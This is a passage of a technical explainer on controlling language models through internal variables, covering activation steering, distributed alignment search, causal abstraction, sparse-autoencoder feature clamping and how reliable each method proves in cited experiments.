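# Steering and editing language models through identified internal variables: how reliable the control is

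## What it means to control a model through an internal variable

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. It computes this prediction through many layers of numbers, and mechanistic interpretability studies what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents this research as a possible route to more reliable control over models as well as to a better understanding of them. If a model stores the topic of a text, the grammatical number of a subject or the carry of an addition in an identifiable place, then changing the contents of that place should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way.

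### Activations, steering and editing

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector that it holds at one layer and one token position while it processes a text is an activation. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer adds something to this vector and passes on the sum. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes the work of one layer as two additions:

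x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from the current position and earlier ones, while the feed-forward block transforms what is already at the current position. The running total is the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds its result back. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that all layers share. After the last layer, another matrix turns the total into scores for the possible next tokens. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream halfway through the model, that vector therefore becomes part of the input to every later layer.

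Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In the usual form, the researcher picks a direction v and a steering strength m, which sets how far the activation moves. In *Why Steering Works* (2026), a layer that would normally produce Wh + b from its input h produces Wh + b + mv instead. Editing means changing the weights W or b, directly or through further training, so that the new behaviour lasts.

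Steering a model by adding the same vector mv on every input has exactly the same effect as editing it by replacing the bias b with b + mv. *Steer2Edit* (2026) builds on this connection and converts steering vectors into changes to the weights that write to the residual stream. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum from prompts through temporary activation vectors to lasting weight changes. In practice, a user can switch steering off, vary its strength or confine it to certain tokens, whereas an edit stays in effect until someone reverses it.

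### Causal abstraction

A high-level variable is a quantity that a person can understand in a simple causal model of a task, such as the carry in addition. It starts as part of a hypothesis about the network, and the network may or may not contain anything that corresponds to it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of others. To intervene on a variable is to override its function and fix its value, which then determines the values of the variables that depend on it.

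Causal abstraction is the relation in which a simple causal model and a network respond alike to corresponding interventions. Physics offers a familiar parallel. One can speed up the molecules of a gas and then work out its pressure from their motion, or one can raise the temperature in the gas law and read the pressure off the equation. If the gas law is a good abstraction of the molecules, the two routes end at the same pressure. For a network L and a causal model H, Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

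τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is its counterpart in the causal model, and τ translates a state of the network into values of the high-level variables. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result with τ. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention into ω(i) and carries it out in the causal model. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call this consistency between the two sides the fundamental rule of abstraction and show that several competing definitions in the literature are special cases of it.

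Two-digit addition is an example simple enough to work through by hand. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, hypothesises that language models add the way schoolchildren do, using a carry that is 1 when the ones digits sum to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 27 + 64 as the base input and 18 + 11 as the source input. The intervention changes only the carry in the base problem, from 1 to the source's value of 0.

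| | Sum of ones digits | Ones digit of answer | Carry | Sum of tens digits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 27 + 64 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 91 |
| Source: 18 + 11 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| Base with the source's carry | 11 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 81 |

The causal model thus predicts 81, which is the wrong sum. This makes the prediction a useful test, because a network that simply adds well would never give that answer. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention on the network. They run it on both problems, record the activation at a chosen layer and position in each run, replace part of the base's activation with the corresponding part of the source's, and let the remaining layers finish.

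The network's answer is informative even when it is not 81. If it stays at 91, the replaced part had no influence on the carry. An answer of 29 suggests that the researcher copied over the whole source problem, and an answer of 89 suggests that they copied the source's ones digit along with its carry. With a source such as 38 + 25, whose carry is also 1, the answer should stay at 91.

A single pair of inputs is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the operation over many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this share as a measure of how closely a causal model approximates a large network, since exact agreement is unrealistic in practice. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*,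 point out that IIA uses only the high-level model's output, regardless of which variables and links produced it.

There is also no guarantee that a model has a carry variable. Small transformers trained only on arithmetic do seem to have one. In the experiments of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), toggling the deciding carry flipped exactly the affected digit. But *MIB* itself warns that general-purpose language models may have no carry variable.

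### Three kinds of handle

To set a variable, one needs to know which part of the activation to change. Networks seldom store each concept in its own neuron, a single entry of the activation vector. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both mismatched. Researchers hypothesised that it used one variable for each pair, "same" or "different", but could not locate either variable in any set of neurons. They found both variables after rotating the activation space so that its coordinate axes pointed in new directions.

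Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the choice of rotation by using gradient descent to learn a subspace of the activation that, when swapped between inputs, behaves like a chosen high-level variable. The learned transformation is called an alignment map, and selected coordinates of the transformed space represent the variable. If π is the projection onto that subspace, the new activation is πh_source + (I − π)h_base, which combines the source's component inside the subspace with the base's component outside it. The method assumes that the variable occupies a flat subspace whose size the researcher fixes beforehand. In standard use, the researcher must also write down the causal model and the expected answers before the search begins.

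A concept direction is a single vector in activation space that researchers associate with a concept. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the common recipes for finding one, which all contrast activations. One recipe subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love", and another averages such differences over many positive and negative examples of a behaviour. Adding the resulting vector during generation should bring out the concept, and subtracting it should suppress it. These recipes need labelled examples but no causal model. They make a narrower assumption than DAS about how the model stores a concept, namely that one direction works for every input and that moving further along it means more of the concept.

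Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder, which detects it in an activation, and a decoder direction, which writes it. Researchers name the features afterwards from the texts that activate them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) mentions a feature for words that begin with "w" in the small model Pythia-70M, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, where raising the feature's value steered the model's text towards the bridge. The method assumes that an activation is a sparse sum, with only a few of many possible concepts present at a time. It also assumes that the entries that make a compact dictionary are the quantities the model computes with. This second assumption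 is a considerable leap, because SAE training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction and involves no high-level variable.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, underlies all three handles. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives each concept its own vector and treats an activation as their sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. If that were true, control would be easy in principle, because one could subtract one concept's vector and add another's without changing the rest of the sum. The idea became popular through word vectors in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman". Even for word vectors, the regularity depended on the test. Lee and colleagues recall that the GloVe vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test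 and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

The strong form of the hypothesis says that networks represent every feature linearly, and the weak form says that they represent some features linearly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as one of the features that networks don't represent linearly. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the model, location, feature and data for each claim. Their survey shows how much results can depend on the choice of feature. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off an activation) distinguished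 black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when researchers probed for "my piece" and "your piece" instead.

Lee and colleagues' list of exceptions includes days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and numbers in two-digit addition, which several models place along a spiral. Geiger and colleagues, however, know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model realises non-linearly, and they count results like the circle as linear features of more than one dimension. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters for control because a curved representation is a more serious obstacle to a concept direction than to DAS. A circle fits inside a plane, so DAS can transfer a weekday intact by interchanging a two-dimensional subspace. No single vector can do the same for every day, because the step from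 Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

The alignment test is informative partly because it allows only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof that, under mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm if curved maps are allowed without limit. A successful alignment would then no longer distinguish a true hypothesis from a false one.

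### What "reliable" can mean

The reliability of control through an internal variable has at least five aspects, and a method can do well on one but badly on another.

Most reports begin with whether the behaviour changes as intended. For the carry, this means that the output changes from 91 to 81. For a concept direction, the target is less exact, such as a friendlier tone, and the degree of success depends on the steering strength.

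A second concern is isolation, which means that an intervention changes its target variable and leaves other variables alone. In the addition example, an answer of 89 would be an obvious failure of isolation, but in open-ended text the unintended changes may be ones nobody checked for. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracked 67 behaviours in three open-weight models and found that side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so that steering behaviour A could amplify behaviour B while steering B suppressed A.

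Control may not extend to new inputs. DAS fits its subspace to a particular set of problems, and the other two methods also depend on the texts they were given. Someone who can set the carry in "The sum of 27 and 64 is" may be unable to set it in a shopping list. Geiger and colleagues note that this concern grows with more flexible search methods, which can more easily fit the peculiarities of their examples.

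To be useful, the control should also improve on prompting or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Both are well-tried tools, and they change what the later layers receive too. Even a perfectly specific intervention has little practical value if a one-sentence instruction does the same job more reliably.

The last question is whether the control works through the claimed mechanism. An abstraction is faithful if the network uses its variables and links in normal operation, and not just if it predicts the effects of the interventions tried. An abstraction can be unfaithful even when the other four answers are all favourable, because those answers concern what the model does after an intervention. As Sutter and colleagues explain, the input determines a variable's value, and that value affects the output. In an interchange, the researcher's own operation can supply the connection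 between these two steps.

Sutter and colleagues illustrate the danger with a thought experiment. In it, a model that handles English grammar correctly has an added neuron that registers whether a subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can pick out a line halfway between the neuron's direction and the verb direction. Swapping the values along that line between "the man" and "the woman" then changes the verb from "is" to "are", as though the model made verbs agree with gender, which it doesn't do without the intervention. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the right behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be faithful.

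Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, similarly distinguish between steering that supplies the model with an answer and steering that supplies it with a state that it then computes from. One can test for the difference by keeping the edited value fixed and changing the next operation. The result should change with the operation if the edit has written a state, but would stay the same if the edit only pushed the model towards one answer.

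How much the fifth question matters depends on what one wants. Geiger and colleagues hold that if a mapping gives full control over the network on one fixed task, there is little more to ask of a causal explanation. They add that people rarely care about one fixed task and want to know what the model will do with untried inputs or after further training. That requires a mapping that follows the way the network itself works. Someone who only needs 81 instead of 91 can ignore the mechanism, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer from that success how the model adds three-digit numbers.

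## Finding a variable with distributed alignment search and setting its value

To change a model's answer from 91 to 81 by changing the carry, a researcher has to guess how the model adds and find where the carry is in the activation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes distributed alignment search (DAS) as a "what-then-where" method because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches the network for its variables.

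### The search step by step

The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small program whose variables can be overwritten, then runs it on many pairs of inputs to produce the training data. Each example holds a base input, a source input, the variable to transfer and the answer the program gives for the base when that variable takes its value from the source. For instance, if the base is 27 + 64 and the variable is the carry, a source of 18 + 11 sets the carry to 0 and the answer becomes 81.

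The pairs must include cases where the hypothesis and its alternatives predict different outputs. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied how models choose a pronoun for someone already introduced in the text. A model might reuse the pronoun the text gave that person, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow the stereotype of the person's occupation. In a first search on Gemma 2 9B, the reuse and most-recent-pronoun hypotheses both reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00. But the search used mixed examples, and two hypotheses can score alike on these because they predict the same pronoun. Trinley and colleagues then built three datasets, each designed to distinguish one hypothesis from the others, and tested every learned subspace on all three. The subspace for the most recent pronoun remained distinct,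 but the subspaces for reuse and stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same data, as if they were largely one subspace.

The researcher next chooses a site, meaning a layer and a token position. At that site, the search learns a matrix A with r rows and d columns, where d is the number of entries in the activation and r, the rank, is the number of dimensions used for the variable. The rows have length one and are at right angles to each other, so AᵀA is the projection π in the interchange h_new = π h_source + (I − π) h_base.

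For example, suppose the base activation is (2, 1), the source activation is (4, 1), and the subspace is the single direction (1, 1)/√2. Projecting an activation onto this direction replaces both entries with their average.

- The base splits into (1.5, 1.5) along the direction and (0.5, −0.5) at right angles to it.
- The source splits into (2.5, 2.5) and (1.5, −1.5).
- The source's first part plus the base's second part is (2.5, 2.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (3, 2).

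The average of the two entries is now 2.5, as in the source, and their difference is still 1, as in the base. The second entry has risen from 1 to 2. Swapping single neurons could not have produced this change, because the second entry was 1 in both inputs.

The remaining layers run on h_new and produce probabilities for the possible answers. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the program's answer, so it is small when the network assigns 81 a high probability. Gradient descent adjusts A to reduce the loss without changing the network's weights. If the program has several variables, each gets its own subspace at right angles to the others. The rest of the activation forms an extra subspace, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as holding activity irrelevant to the program. Finally, the researcher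 freezes A and measures IIA on pairs not used in the search.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes the logical "and" of two inputs. Its hidden layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and its output layer adds the two rotated values and subtracts 1.8. A positive total means "true". The input (0, 1) gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94 and a total of −1.2, so the answer is "false". The input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28 and a total of 0.08, so the answer is "true".

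Suppose the base (0, 1) receives its first input from the source (1, 1). Both inputs are then true, so the program outputs "true". Exchanging the first hidden neuron gives hidden values of 0.60 and 0.94, and the network wrongly outputs "false" with a total of −0.26. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, exchanging the first coordinate and rotating the result forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true". The first exchange fails because the network encodes the variable across both neurons.

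### Rank, site and baselines

If the rank is too small, the intervention can miss part of the variable. A larger rank copies more of the source activation, and at full rank the intervention copies all of it, including everything else encoded at that site. Choosing the rank for an activation with 1,024 entries would in principle require trying every value from 1 to 1,024.

Distributed alignment search needs a separate search for each layer and position. Muratore and Mathis needed between 52 and 96 training runs for each combination of model and variable in one set of experiments, and 1,188 runs in all. The score for the best layer is the highest of many attempts, so it can be much higher than the average over layers.

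Researchers usually keep only inputs that the model answers correctly. If the model miscalculates the source's carry, its activation presumably holds the wrong value, and a perfect transfer of that value would count as an error. With this filter, however, the result describes only the cases in which the model succeeds.

An IIA is hard to interpret without baselines. Swapping the whole activation shows whether the site holds the variable and how much selecting only part of the activation improves the result. Swapping a random subspace of the same rank shows how often the predicted answer appears when the intervention does almost nothing. That rate can be high. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, where half of the pairs asked about a different attribute of a city from the one the researchers had changed, a random subspace averaged 61 per cent for the continent, while the whole-activation swap averaged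 48 per cent.

Muratore and Mathis list these baselines beside DAS for the tasks in the *MIB* benchmark. The table gives the percentage IIA at the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets. The first variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

| Intervention | Option position, Gemma 2 2B | Option position, Llama 3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma 2 2B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
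|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
| Whole activation | 77 (44) | 68 (46) | 35 (29) | 45 (35) |
| DAS | 93 (77) | 91 (77) | 35 (31) | 65 (54) |

DAS clearly finds something for the option position in both models. For the carry, it scores 20 points higher than the whole-activation swap in Llama but no higher at the best layer in Gemma, so these results are no evidence that Gemma has a carry variable of the kind the program describes. The arithmetic figures are also somewhat uncertain because they differ between versions of the benchmark's paper.

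A third baseline is an untrained network, which cannot contain the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on randomly initialised networks that performed at chance. The search could not raise IIA above 50 per cent in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a layer that large contains many accidental mechanisms for the search to find. Language models have very large layers, so this baseline is more important for them than for the networks DAS was first used on.

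### From a small network to language models

The first full test used the task with two pairs of objects, where one variable for each pair records whether its objects match. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to perfect accuracy on this task. In the first layer, which had 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 0.97 with two dimensions per variable and 1.00 with eight, although eight per variable takes up the whole layer. The best alignment with sets of neurons reached only 0.73. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they show that an alignment exists but are weaker evidence of how well it generalizes.

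The same paper gave early evidence that a perfect score can be misleading. In its second experiment, a fine-tuned BERT model judged whether one sentence entailed another that differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for whether the first word entailed the second, again with an IIA of 1.00. A second search inside that subspace then split it almost perfectly into one part for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the identities of the two words, and a later layer could compute the entailment relation from them. In the matching task, the corresponding split failed, with an IIA of 0.51 where chance was 0.50. The first score alone would not have revealed this difference between the two networks.

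Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed the search over ranks and applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, so early in training the intervention mixes the base and source activations. Lowering a temperature parameter during training pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and the coordinates whose weights end at 1 form the subspace. Successful searches needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the activation for each variable.

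Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca whether an amount of money lay between two limits, and it answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. They compared four programs that all solve the task perfectly but use different intermediate variables.

| Variables in the program | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
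| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two programs that check limits scored far above their baselines, and the other two scored only slightly above theirs. The alignments also held when the prompt changed. A subspace learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars reached an IIA of 0.95 with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. The subspaces for both checks still reached 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the question, and also when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

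Boundless DAS also found alignments in a randomly initialised model of the same design, with an IIA of up to 69 per cent, close to the 66 per cent achieved by always giving the most common answer. On the transfer tests, the IIA of all these alignments fell to zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca implements the program with two checks. Their evidence favours it over the two programs without such checks, but they acknowledge that even if an abstraction scored perfectly, others might also be correct. A failed search is inconclusive too, because the variable may be stored in a non-linear way or nobody may have thought to test the right program.

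The token position still had to be chosen. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice with a hypernetwork, a second network whose output configures the intervention on the first. The hypernetwork finds the positions at which the model represents a concept and constructs the subspace for them. With Llama 3 8B, it achieved the best results at the time on RAVEL, a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity. This more powerful search raises a problem similar to that of the oversized random network, because the hypernetwork might add new information to the model instead of finding what is already there. Sun and colleagues made several design decisions to reduce this risk.

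DAS can also decide between accounts of how a model does an ordinary task. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. A model could convert both to the same unit. It could also subtract the logarithms of the numerals, subtract those of the units, and add the two differences. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute about 1.96 and the units −2, so the total is −0.04 and the second quantity is slightly larger.

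Each intervention used two sources, one for the numeral difference and one for the unit difference. Sasaki and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples and tested on 1,000 others. The intervention should have changed the answer in half of the test examples, so chance accuracy was 0.5. In Qwen3-4B-Base, interchange intervention accuracy at the last token of the second unit ranged from 0.876 to 0.955 across four layers and three random seeds. Programs that used the converted quantities, or the separate numerals and units, also beat chance but scored lower with the same total number of dimensions. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied that number from 256 to 2,048.

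The DAS result supports treating the two differences as variables, but it does not by itself support the word "heuristics" in the title, because the program that supplied the predicted answers adds the differences exactly and is always right. The evidence for heuristics comes from a regression. For comparisons close to a tie, the signs of the two differences explained 76 per cent of the variance in the model's preference, and their exact sizes explained 6 per cent. The model seems to rely on which numeral is bigger and which unit is bigger without taking exact account of the sizes of the differences, which is why it makes mistakes when the two nearly cancel out.

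### From interchange to request

An interchange can set a variable only to a value that another input supplies. To remove the carry from 27 + 64, one has to find an addition without a carry, run the model on it and copy its component. Finding such a donor input is easy in an experiment, but a user who wants to control a model would rather specify the value directly. DAS also leaves the coordinates of its subspace unlabelled. If it assigns 16 dimensions to the option position, the researcher still does not know which point means "third option", and there may be no donor for an unusual state such as an even split between two options.

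Muratore and Mathis address this with Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI). DAS uses only the high-level program's answers, so the researcher can skip the program and state the expected answers directly. The statement consists of an outcome library and a transport rule.

The outcome library lists the candidate answers to a prompt, one for each value of the variable. For the carry in 27 + 64, it contains 91 and 81. For a multiple-choice question with options labeled X, C, P and A, it contains those labels in that order. The frozen model assigns a probability to each entry. If it gives 0.70 to C and 0.05 to each of the others, the library holds 0.85 of the total probability. Dividing by 0.85 gives the shares (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which Muratore and Mathis call the reading q. The second option has the largest share, so q indicates that option as the model's answer.

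The transport rule says what the reading should become after an interchange. In the simplest rule, the base takes over the source's reading. If the source is a question with the labels K, B, Q and D whose fourth option is correct, the base should switch from C to A, the fourth label in its own list. The model must therefore transfer the position, and copying the source's label D would count as a failure. A second rule covers variables that matter only to some prompts:

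τ = γ q(source) + (1 − γ) q(base)

Here γ is 1 if the base prompt is a question about the variable and 0 otherwise. Changing a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent but not the answer to a question about its language.

The search then learns a subspace A with the same interchange as in DAS. It pairs prompts at random and minimises the distance between the reading after the interchange and the target τ. Because the target comes from the frozen model, it includes the model's mistakes. This helped on 2,241 school science questions, of which Gemma 2 2B answered about 80 per cent correctly. When the source was a held-out question that the model got wrong, the edited model reproduced the wrong answer 85.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.1 per cent for a subspace trained on the correct answers.

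PSI finds variables about as well as DAS. On the carry, PSI's best layers reached 64 per cent in Llama and 46 per cent in Gemma. When both methods were trained equally on the option position in Gemma, PSI scored 90.2 per cent and DAS 91.7. In a further experiment, shuffling the pairings of sources and bases lowered scores by at most 1.3 points, whereas drawing the sources from a narrower set of prompts lowered them by 5.6. When building data for either method, variety among the sources seems to matter more than carefully matching them to bases.

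### Setting a value without a donor

The library gives the researcher a language for requests. A request is a target reading, such as "all the probability on the third option", and a small controller converts it into an edit inside the learned subspace:

ζ = G [lo(τ*) − lo(q)]

h_new = h_base + Aᵀζ

The symbol lo stands for log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of each share to the last share. Suppose the model's reading for a carry is (0.9, 0.1) and the request is (0.1, 0.9). The log-odds must then fall from 2.2 to −2.2, and the learned matrix G converts this change of −4.4 into a movement ζ within the subspace. If the model already gives the requested reading, the difference is zero and so is the edit. Training adjusts A and G together. Half of the requests come from the readings of other prompts, and half are drawn at random from all possible readings.

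Muratore and Mathis tested this control at two sites in Gemma 2 2B, one for the option position and one for the carry. They made requests with one unambiguous right answer for held-out prompts and let the model write freely. The model gave the requested answer in 94.8 per cent of cases for the option position and 63.7 per cent for the carry. With a donor whose reading was closest to the request, the carry figure was 50.8 per cent, which is about chance. For requests that no prompt in the data exhibits, the method's readings missed the target by 0.10 on average, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.18 for the nearest donor and 0.44 for no edit.

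The controller that reached 94.8 per cent in the PSI subspace reached 34.2 per cent in a random one, so the choice of subspace matters a great deal. It reached 81.7 per cent in a DAS subspace and 83.9 per cent in one made from principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Passing an interchange test therefore did not make a subspace easier to write to than choosing it by variance did, with no such test. PSI's extra success came from also training the subspace for control, which raised control by 7.9 points and lowered IIA by 1.9. Longer training for interchange alone did not close the gap.

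The result for the carry is lower partly because its answers are three tokens long, and the edited model often writes a number that is neither of the two sums in the library. When only those two sums are compared, the model ranks the requested one higher in 93.2 per cent of cases. A different training objective, which also rewards the model for keeping its probability on the two sums, raises the success rate in free writing to 75.0 per cent but lowers the share of cases in which the requested sum ranks higher to 77.3 per cent. The researcher has to choose between moving the variable more strongly and keeping the answer within the expected range.

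The edits are also large. Muratore and Mathis cap their length at the 95th percentile of the distance between the activations of randomly paired training prompts. At the option-position site the cap is 104.4, measured over the whole activation, so an edit may move the activation about as far as replacing the prompt with an unrelated one would. For the carry the cap is 208.6, measured inside the subspace. The edits stay within the learned dimensions, but later layers receive the whole activation, and the rest of the output distribution also shifts somewhat.

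PSI depends on the model having a clear reading to begin with. For questions about a city's continent, the most probable library entry was correct on only 43.8 per cent of prompts, and PSI trailed DAS in all six comparisons on this group of tasks. Writing the library can also take more work than it seems, since the library for a carry requires working out both sums. The work is trivial for four option labels, but for a variable such as the friendliness of a reply, it is hard to think of a short list of answers that would cover most of what the model might write.

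## Steering with concept directions and dictionary features

Steering with concept directions or dictionary features doesn't require a list of expected answers, so it suits variables such as the friendliness of a reply. However, someone has to judge from free text whether the steering worked, and success depends heavily on choices that the formulas don't specify.

### Obtaining a concept direction

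Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on the same data in *AXBENCH*. For each of 500 concepts, they collected 144 pairs of instructions and replies. In half the pairs, GPT-4o-mini wrote a reply that brings in the concept. In the other half, the reply is what the model being steered would normally write. The examples for one concept cost less than one US cent.

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on all the texts, averages the activations from each half and subtracts:

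w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

If the averages are (5, 2) and (2, −2), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives w = (0.6, 0.8). Steering replaces each activation h with h + αw, where α is the steering strength. With α = 10, the activation (1, 1) becomes (7, 9). The vector w also works as a detector, because the dot product h·w tends to be larger for tokens in texts with the concept. In this example, steering raises h·w from 1.4 to 11.4.

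Researchers can also train a linear probe to detect the concept. They use gradient descent to find a vector w for which σ(h·w), a number between 0 and 1, is close to 1 for tokens from texts with the concept and close to 0 for the others. They then add αw as before. Neither method tests how adding the vector changes the model's output, so a direction can separate the two sets of texts well and still have little effect on what the model writes.

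A researcher can instead train the vector on the wanted outputs. The model's weights stay frozen, the vector w goes into every activation at the chosen layer, and gradient descent adjusts w to minimise

−Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t; h ← h + w)

where x is the instruction and y_t is the t-th token of the wanted reply. The loss is small when the steered model gives that reply a high probability. This is the ordinary objective of fine-tuning, but with one vector to learn instead of all the weights. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, a vector trained in this way with a fixed strength of 1 steered worse than any other method.

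Their own method, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), learns detection and steering together. It computes a detection value for each token, a_i = max(0, h_i·w), averages the k largest values in the text and adds that multiple of w to every token:

h_i ← h_i + (average of the k largest a) · w

Suppose the detection values in a five-token text are 0, 4, 1, 6 and 0, and k is 2. The two largest average 5, so every token moves by 5w. The loss combines the term for the wanted reply, which trains the vector to produce the concept, with a penalty on the remaining detection values, of which only the 1 is nonzero here. The penalty discourages the vector from responding to every token. After training, the researcher sets the strength α by hand and steers with h + αw. ReFT-r1 was the only steering method in the comparison to come close to fine-tuning.

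### Adding a feature or clamping it

An SAE encodes an activation h as a list of feature values, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), most of which are zero, and decodes the list into an approximate copy of h, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each feature f has its own column d in W_dec, usually scaled to length one, which can be used like any other steering vector. In additive steering, the new activation is h + αd.

Clamping fixes the value of the feature instead. The researcher encodes the activation, overwrites the feature's value z_f with a chosen value c, and decodes the altered list. The other values have not changed, so the result is ĥ + (c − z_f)d. The copy ĥ is imperfect, however, and the difference h − ĥ, the reconstruction error, contains whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Adding it back cancels ĥ and leaves

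h_new = h + (c − z_f)d

Clamping with the error restored is therefore also an addition along d, but its size depends on how active the feature already is.

| Feature value at the token | Movement when clamped to 100 | Movement when adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +97 | +100 |
| 40 | +60 | +100 |
| 120 | −20 | +100 |

If the researcher leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, later layers receive an altered activation even when c equals the feature's original value. Any change in behaviour then combines the effect of the feature with the effect of omitting the error.

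Clamping worked worse than addition on average when Wu and colleagues tried both, although it looks closer to setting a variable because it gives every token the same value. It improved markedly from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion one. They also found that low clamping values had much the same effect as high ones, in that replies contained more of the concept and followed the instruction less closely. A variant that only raises values below the target made no significant difference, so the occasional lowering of values above the target does not seem to be the problem.

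### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of feature steering dates from May 2024. Anthropic researchers extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and, according to UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), clamped chosen features to artificially high or low values. One, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, responds to both pictures and mentions of the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model's replies began to focus on the bridge when this feature was turned up, and the public could talk to the altered model for a short time. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

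The experiments tested whether Anthropic had interpreted its features correctly. Texts that activate a feature show only what it responds to, while turning the feature up shows that it can also influence what the model writes. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes these tests as qualitative and the results as promising. Such tests do not measure the success rate over many features and prompts, how much answer quality suffers, or whether asking the model to mention the bridge would have worked as well. The bridge feature was also one of the most striking cases, so it is a poor guide to how a typical feature will behave.

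### Features for input and features for output

Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this often selects the wrong kind of feature. They distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the text the model reads, from output features, which make the model produce the concept.

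Both scores use a list of 20 tokens for each feature. The list comes from the logit lens, a shortcut that applies the model's final matrix directly to the feature's decoder direction, as if that direction were the last activation before a prediction. The 20 tokens with the highest resulting values make up the list. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on the list.

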